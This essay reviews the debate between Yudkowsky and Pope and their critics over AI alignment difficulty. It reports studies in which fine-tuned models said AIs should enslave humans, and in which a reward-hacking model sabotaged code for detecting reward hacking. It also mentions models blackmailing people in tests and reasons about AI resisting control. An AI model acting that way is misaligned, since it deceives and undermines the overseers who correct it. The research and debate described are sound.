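There is a separate dispute about how closely an AI's values must match human values. Yudkowsky's thesis of *value fragility* is that a future guided by values that miss even one part of human values could be worth almost nothing. For example, a mind without boredom might replay one highly optimised experience for eternity, and a mind that placed no value on consciousness might create a future with great achievements and nobody to enjoy them. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that removing a whole component, as these examples do, is a rather specific way for values to be slightly different. It doesn't follow that a small error in every component would be as bad.

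In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked whether language models had made it look easier to get human values into a machine, which sounds hopeless if those values are both fragile and complicated. In an old essay, Yudkowsky imagines a genie that, when asked to get your mother out of a building, throws her out instead of carrying her. GPT-4 can easily identify what is wrong with that.

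Barnett paraphrases the answer from Yudkowsky and his colleagues as "The genie knows but doesn't care". They say they always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it act on them. In Barnett's paraphrase, pointing an AI in any chosen direction is about 99% of the problem, and choosing the right direction is the other 1%.

Barnett agrees that the pessimists never thought the problem was getting an AI to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values. His claim is about specifying them. People now have something close to a function that takes a situation and returns a reasonable human judgement of it, and a program can call that function. Human values may be complicated, but the instruction "do what this function rates highly" is short. He thinks pessimists who expected such a function to be hard to obtain should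 now consider alignment somewhat easier.

Some of the disagreement that followed was about what "human values" means. Barnett meant the answers people give when asked what they value or would do. Yudkowsky means something more like what people would want with much better information and reflection, which neither GPT-4 nor a random passer-by can supply on request. Barnett's argument does seem to rule out the careless genie, at least for everyday requests. It doesn't show that a powerful AI would adopt the function as its aim, or that the function would still give good answers about the bizarre situations a powerful optimiser might create. To learn what models do with the values they understand, we have to look at their behaviour.

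### Models that misbehaved

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. In a control experiment, a model trained on equally insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class did not become broadly misaligned.

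Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that nobody trained the model to talk about enslaving humans, and that a small amount of narrow training changed its conduct in areas the training didn't cover. But the control experiment fits Pope's view fairly well. The same code had different effects depending on what it implied about the assistant's intentions, as if the model had learned from human text that people who secretly sabotage their customers tend to be bad in other ways. If so, training in good conduct might also generalise through human concepts.

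In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied a failure closer to ordinary practice. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model documents or instructions describing such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew the tricks would work. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted over many steps.

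That last result is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, since the model behaved well in situations the training covered and badly elsewhere. But when the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating and most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same rewards had a different effect once the context changed, which is closer to Pope's 2023 view that a reward's effect depends on what the agent is thinking when it earns it. Still, the researchers knew which tasks were open to cheating, and a developer who doesn't know has less reason to tell the model that cheating is acceptable. We also can't tell from either experiment what a system strong enough to resist correction would do.

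### The debate with Liron Shapira

Pope made his most optimistic claim well before these results, in an October 2023 debate on Twitter Spaces with Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who largely shares Yudkowsky's views. In the recording, which Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope says he thinks alignment "has been basically solved" for a couple of years, thanks to RLHF and training models to imitate human demonstrations. He put the chance of doom at 4%, while Shapira put it at about 50% by 2040.

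Pope compared alignment to car suspension in the 1960s. A suspension from then might fail on a modern high-performance car, but engineers already knew how to build suspensions and would keep improving them as cars got faster. He thought GPT-4 was clearly better aligned than the first InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and saw no reason for capabilities to leap so far ahead that alignment techniques stopped working. He expected current techniques to work imperfectly on a typical superintelligence, though well enough to avoid human extinction, which is a weaker claim than "basically solved" suggests.

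Shapira objected that RLHF works only while people can judge what they are rating. Anyone can mark down a model for praising Hitler, but reviewers might approve a DNA sequence from a future model because they see nothing wrong with it. If someone then put that DNA into an organism, the organism could spread, and two days later everyone could die. He added that OpenAI itself had started a project on aligning superintelligence because it didn't expect RLHF to be enough. Pope thought OpenAI was giving too little weight to the evidence from deep learning.

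On the DNA example, Pope replied that a model's abilities stay close to its data. He said that to become good at bioengineering, a model would need data that distinguished good work from bad, and that people could understand at least some of those labels and use them for oversight. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an automated experiment can score whether a molecule binds to its target, and a model can learn from millions of such scores without anyone learning to recognise a dangerous molecule. Shapira thought a good enough reasoner could go far beyond its data, as people did when they worked out how to reach the moon. Pope considered this greatly exaggerated, but he conceded at the end that it was still somewhat mysterious how far reasoning can take a system beyond its training.

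He also denied that the overseer has to be as clever as the system it oversees. In the brain, he said, a fairly simple "steering system" rewards a much more intelligent learning system, and this arrangement produces human values reasonably well. Shapira answered that the steering system can be simple because it usually has another chance to correct mistakes. A person who does something foolish feels the consequences and learns from them, but a superintelligence might not leave anyone able to correct it.

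## Whose predictions and frameworks deserve trust

In his first comment under Pope's post, Yudkowsky called it "kinda long" and asked Pope to name its strongest part, so that he could check one sample if he found the time. He also wondered why anyone would respond to an unrehearsed podcast when he had written more detailed arguments elsewhere. He later suggested choosing an item from *AGI Ruin*.

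Pope had already replied, in 2022, to the argument from human evolution, which is item 16 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He said that in seven months this reply had drawn less than 5% of the discussion that his response to the podcast got in a day.

Many readers thought Yudkowsky had been rude. Pessimists often complain that critics ignore their arguments, but Pope had gone through them one at a time. One reader, a past donor to Yudkowsky's institute, said the comment had slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of doom. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had already debated able critics at length, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and that discussing one point was better than ignoring the post. Another reader thought Yudkowsky didn't need to reply, because Pope's post was really meant for people who had heard the podcast.

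That last reader seems right. Someone who tells a large audience that everyone will die should expect objections to what the audience heard. But refuting the short version of an argument doesn't refute the long one, so Pope's older reply to item 16 deserves more attention than it got.

### Learning while running

Pope told Yudkowsky that he considered the section on self-improvement the strongest in his post, though he most wanted a reply to the one on evolution. Yudkowsky had said on the podcast that current AI does not get "smarter as you run it", as people do over their lives. Pope read this as a claim about training and called it wrong. He wrote that models improve throughout training and also get better at learning. Given the same new examples, a model with little pretraining tends to memorise them or rely on shallow shortcuts, while one with more pretraining draws broader lessons.

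Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He had meant that GPT-4, once finished, doesn't get smarter each time somebody uses it. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him. The confusion arose because Pope compares a human lifetime to a training run, whereas Yudkowsky compares evolution to the training run and a lifetime to the use of the finished model.

Pope then updated *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* with a revised answer. Developers usually have an AI attempt tasks, score the results and update the AI in separate steps. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played a batch of games, checked who had won and then adjusted its weights, so it learned nothing during a game. DeepMind could have had it update after each move, but this would have required a second system to judge the moves. OpenAI could likewise have kept training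 GPT-4 on its users' conversations, at greater expense and with the risk that some users would deliberately feed it bad data. Other researchers had built AIs that learn continuously, and these did not need vastly less data. Pope concluded that current AI could learn continually, though less well than people, so there was no latent ability for a single improvement to unlock.

The modest results of continual learners in 2023 don't rule out a much better one. A trained model can also adapt without changing its weights, by using information in its input. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and a 2026 test shows how much it has improved.

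The test is ARC-AGI-3, which challenges AI agents to "adapt on the fly to novel ...", according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that the agents receive no rules or stated goal. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. OpenAI's previous flagship later reached 7.8%, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra*. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one.

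Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes notes in which Astra recorded the level it was on in one game, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and what each control did. A finished model can therefore get better at an unfamiliar game while it plays. Pope was right that this didn't require a new paradigm. But notes on one game are much less than a lifetime of accumulated skill, and a rise from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months doesn't look gradual.

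### Smooth averages and sudden tasks

Pope has an answer to that. He expects ability on a single task to jump, as it did in Go, while competence across many tasks rises smoothly. Suppose overall competence $A$ is the share of $N$ tasks that a system can do, and that it becomes able to do task $i$ at time $t_i$. Then

$$A(t)=\frac{\text{number of tasks with } t_i\le t}{N}.$$

With 1,000 tasks, each jump raises $A$ by a tenth of a percentage point, so the total looks smooth if the jumps come at different times. But if one advance unlocks 400 tasks at once, $A$ rises by 40 points. Pope's forecast therefore depends on most jumps having separate causes, and one can't tell from the history of any single task whether they do.

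ARC-AGI-3 is a single test, and like Go it has exact scores. Marcus suspects that recent models do best where answers can be checked, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world work. The jump in scores is therefore compatible with Pope's view.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a broader measure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Anthropic redacted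 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

A doubled pace means a year's progress takes six months. That is fast, but it isn't a leap to superiority in everything, and Pope predicted that progress would be smooth, not that it would be slow. The cause fits his view less well, because AI that helps build better AI is the feedback loop Yudkowsky has long worried about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Such progress could be smooth and still give developers very little time to test each model before the next one arrives.

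### Pope's case against the cynics

On the podcast, Yudkowsky said that the optimists had not yet met the real difficulties of alignment and were waiting for painful experience to turn them into "grizzled old cynics" who knew why the work is hard. Pope found this patronising and thought that such cynics had a poor record. For example, classical learning theory had led people to expect that a network with far more weights than it needed would memorise its training data and fail on anything new. Large networks turned out to generalise well, and the theorists revised their assumptions only after seeing this.

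Pope thinks Yudkowsky belongs with those theorists. In an old essay, Yudkowsky mocked people who expected a neural network to think because it resembled the brain, and called this "science by voodoo doll". His logic was sound, since two things can share one property and differ in all the others. Pope makes much the same point about comparisons between AI and evolution. But Yudkowsky also wrote that when these people switch on their network, "nothing happens", and that prediction held up poorly over the next two decades.

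Pope's other example is about generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network learns to make fake images while another learns to spot them. Yudkowsky was arguing with Christiano about a plan to align AI with a complicated recursive system. He doubted it could work on the first try, and said that in a world where it could, "GANs worked on the first try too". According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they did, after less than a day's work. Yudkowsky had offered GANs as evidence of how easily new ideas work in machine learning, so by his own reasoning the true story should have made him somewhat more hopeful about Christiano's plan, although one bad guess about the field's history proves little by itself.

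Pope and Yudkowsky also disagree about what Yudkowsky's mistakes would imply. Yudkowsky told Bankless that he must be wrong about something, but compared the situation to building a first rocket, where an engineer's mistake rarely makes the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that Yudkowsky is a commentator giving reasons why the rocket will fail, not the engineer building it, and that the rocket's chances improve if some of those reasons are wrong. Pope's reply holds for mistakes in specific arguments for doom, but not for mistakes about things Yudkowsky hasn't considered, which could make the problem harder or easier.

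Yudkowsky also said that in cryptography people prove their expertise by breaking systems, and he hoped some of them would move on to AI. Pope objects that everyone can see when a code is broken, while alignment researchers rarely agree on what counts as a break. His example is the "optimization demon", a hypothetical pattern that exploits flaws in a search process to keep itself going. A forum user constructed a 16-dimensional case in which gradient descent produced one. About two and a half years later, someone else tried 1,000 dimensions, still far fewer than a real network has, and got very different results. People disagreed about what either experiment meant. Pope uses this to argue against trusting the experts that security culture would pick out, but optimists have had the same poor feedback, so there is also a limit to how much anyone should trust their intuitions.

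### Garfinkel on deference

The researcher Ben Garfinkel had made a longer case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He worried that newcomers were deferring to Yudkowsky, adopting his near-certainty of doom because they trusted his judgement, without having checked his argument. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

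Garfinkel listed forecasts by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought that his own small team would probably build a transhuman AI around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself, without needing much computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since driven most of the progress. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project far removed from deep learning that Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

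Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the bad examples on purpose and that a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would look better. Garfinkel also noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often warned against it.

The researcher Richard Ngo replied that the conclusion was plainly false. He wrote that most people have no record of failed big claims because they never make any, and that for those who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this and still take his worldview seriously. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that the exact numbers matter to anyone making decisions. Preventing a deadly pandemic saves the future in only one world in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in more than half of worlds if that chance is below 50%.

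Ngo answered with a calculation of his own. Suppose that an organisation built around Yudkowsky's research is useful only if certain key claims are true, and that Yudkowsky puts their probability at 90% while everyone else says 10%. Cut his figure in half for overconfidence and give it 30% of the weight:

$$0.3\times 0.45+0.7\times 0.10=0.205.$$

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable as it would at 10%, which Ngo considered a small difference compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI safety. His example works because it starts from moderate probabilities. Shah's example involves a probability so close to 1 that the small remaining chance matters a great deal, so a forecaster's calibration is very important in that case.

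Garfinkel later conceded that his essay had not supported its main claim well enough. He still held that being first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, and may have reached it early by being too confident.

Yudkowsky's track record has no bearing on whether his arguments are sound, and Garfinkel mostly did not address them. A track record is useful to people who can't check an argument for themselves. Anyone who has seen the CoinRun agent run past the coin can judge whether an agent can behave well in training while pursuing the wrong goal, regardless of what Yudkowsky believed about nanotechnology in 1999. The record should affect how much weight readers give his step from "this could happen" to "this will almost certainly happen", because that step depends heavily on his judgement.

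### Four years of forecasts

In April 2026 a LessWrong reviewer, who was not an alignment researcher, checked how each item in *AGI Ruin* had held up. The reviewer still agreed with most of the list but found that Christiano's predictions had matched events better. Christiano had replied to *AGI Ruin* within days in 2022 and accepted about half of it. He expected developers to train AI on many short tasks, and expected AI to speed up work such as software engineering well before it could do anything like build nanotechnology alone. He also expected the first big scientific gains to come from people working closely with AI tools. The reviewer thought all of this described 2026 well.

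Yudkowsky had offered far fewer forecasts to check. The reviewer complained that he relied heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without saying how powerful he meant. Yudkowsky often replies to such complaints that one can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. The reviewer answered that some people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had predicted the path quite well, so perhaps they also understood the physics better.

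In one item that is about present systems, Yudkowsky wrote that no AI can learn to drive red cars without also learning to drive blue ones, meaning that useful skills bring dangerous ones with them. The reviewer called this wrong in practice, because companies spend billions of dollars training particular skills, and those skills then improve much faster than others. A commenter replied that software engineering, the skill companies train hardest, is one of the dangerous ones, because it speeds up AI development. The commenter also doubted that anyone could make a model much better at alignment research without making it better at everything else.

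Other commenters thought the reviewer had exaggerated the gap between Christiano and Yudkowsky as forecasters. One recalled that Christiano had lost their bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. This commenter also said that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to the slow takeoff he used to expect, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Another replied that several people besides Christiano had shared his forecasts, and that deferring to Yudkowsky's circle would have made their forecasts worse.

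There was also an objection to using present systems as evidence at all. Suppose that the danger from an AI with ability $c$ is

$$R(c)=\max(0,\;c-c^*),$$

where $c^*$ is the ability at which it could successfully resist control. Ability can rise steadily for years while $R$ stays at zero, and then an ordinary upgrade takes it past $c^*$. If danger behaves like this, good forecasts about the years before the threshold say little about what follows it. They do still count in favour of the forecaster's understanding of how AI develops, which is relevant to guessing where the threshold is and how much useful safety work AI can do before reaching it.

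### Can anyone test the case for doom?

In a November 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett and two colleagues turn the complaint about vague forecasts into a charge of bad science. All three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. They say they don't need to see an unfriendly superintelligence to believe in the risk, but they want the theory behind the prediction to make testable claims about weaker systems. Without such claims, they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable".

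Barnett and colleagues' main example is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is very weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out that people know a lot about colleagues from other sources, including their own experience of being human, and that nobody selected the colleague from millions of candidates for seeming generous.

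Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in real misbehaviour, such as models blackmailing people in tests or cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, and that Hitler was himself a person. But people have done nearly everything at some point, so a theory of "human drives" can explain almost any bad behaviour too. To test the theories against each other, each side would have to predict what a model will do in a new situation. One commenter added that the distinction may not matter much, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

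Another reader defended arguments from logic, saying that if there is good reason to think deception appears only in very capable systems, its absence from weak ones is not evidence against it. This reader also complained that when researchers do produce a small example in the laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial. This is a fair defence of taking the risk seriously, but it can't justify near-certainty, because a long chain of untested reasoning can fail at any step.

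Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that developers get only one try. They argue that power comes in degrees, and that Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which it can resist control in some circumstances but people can still find and correct its faults. If they are right, corrections that work on one generation of models should keep working, with adjustments, on the next, which people can check as models improve. Yudkowsky expects these corrections to fail at some point, but he has not named a level of ability at which their continued success would show that he was wrong.
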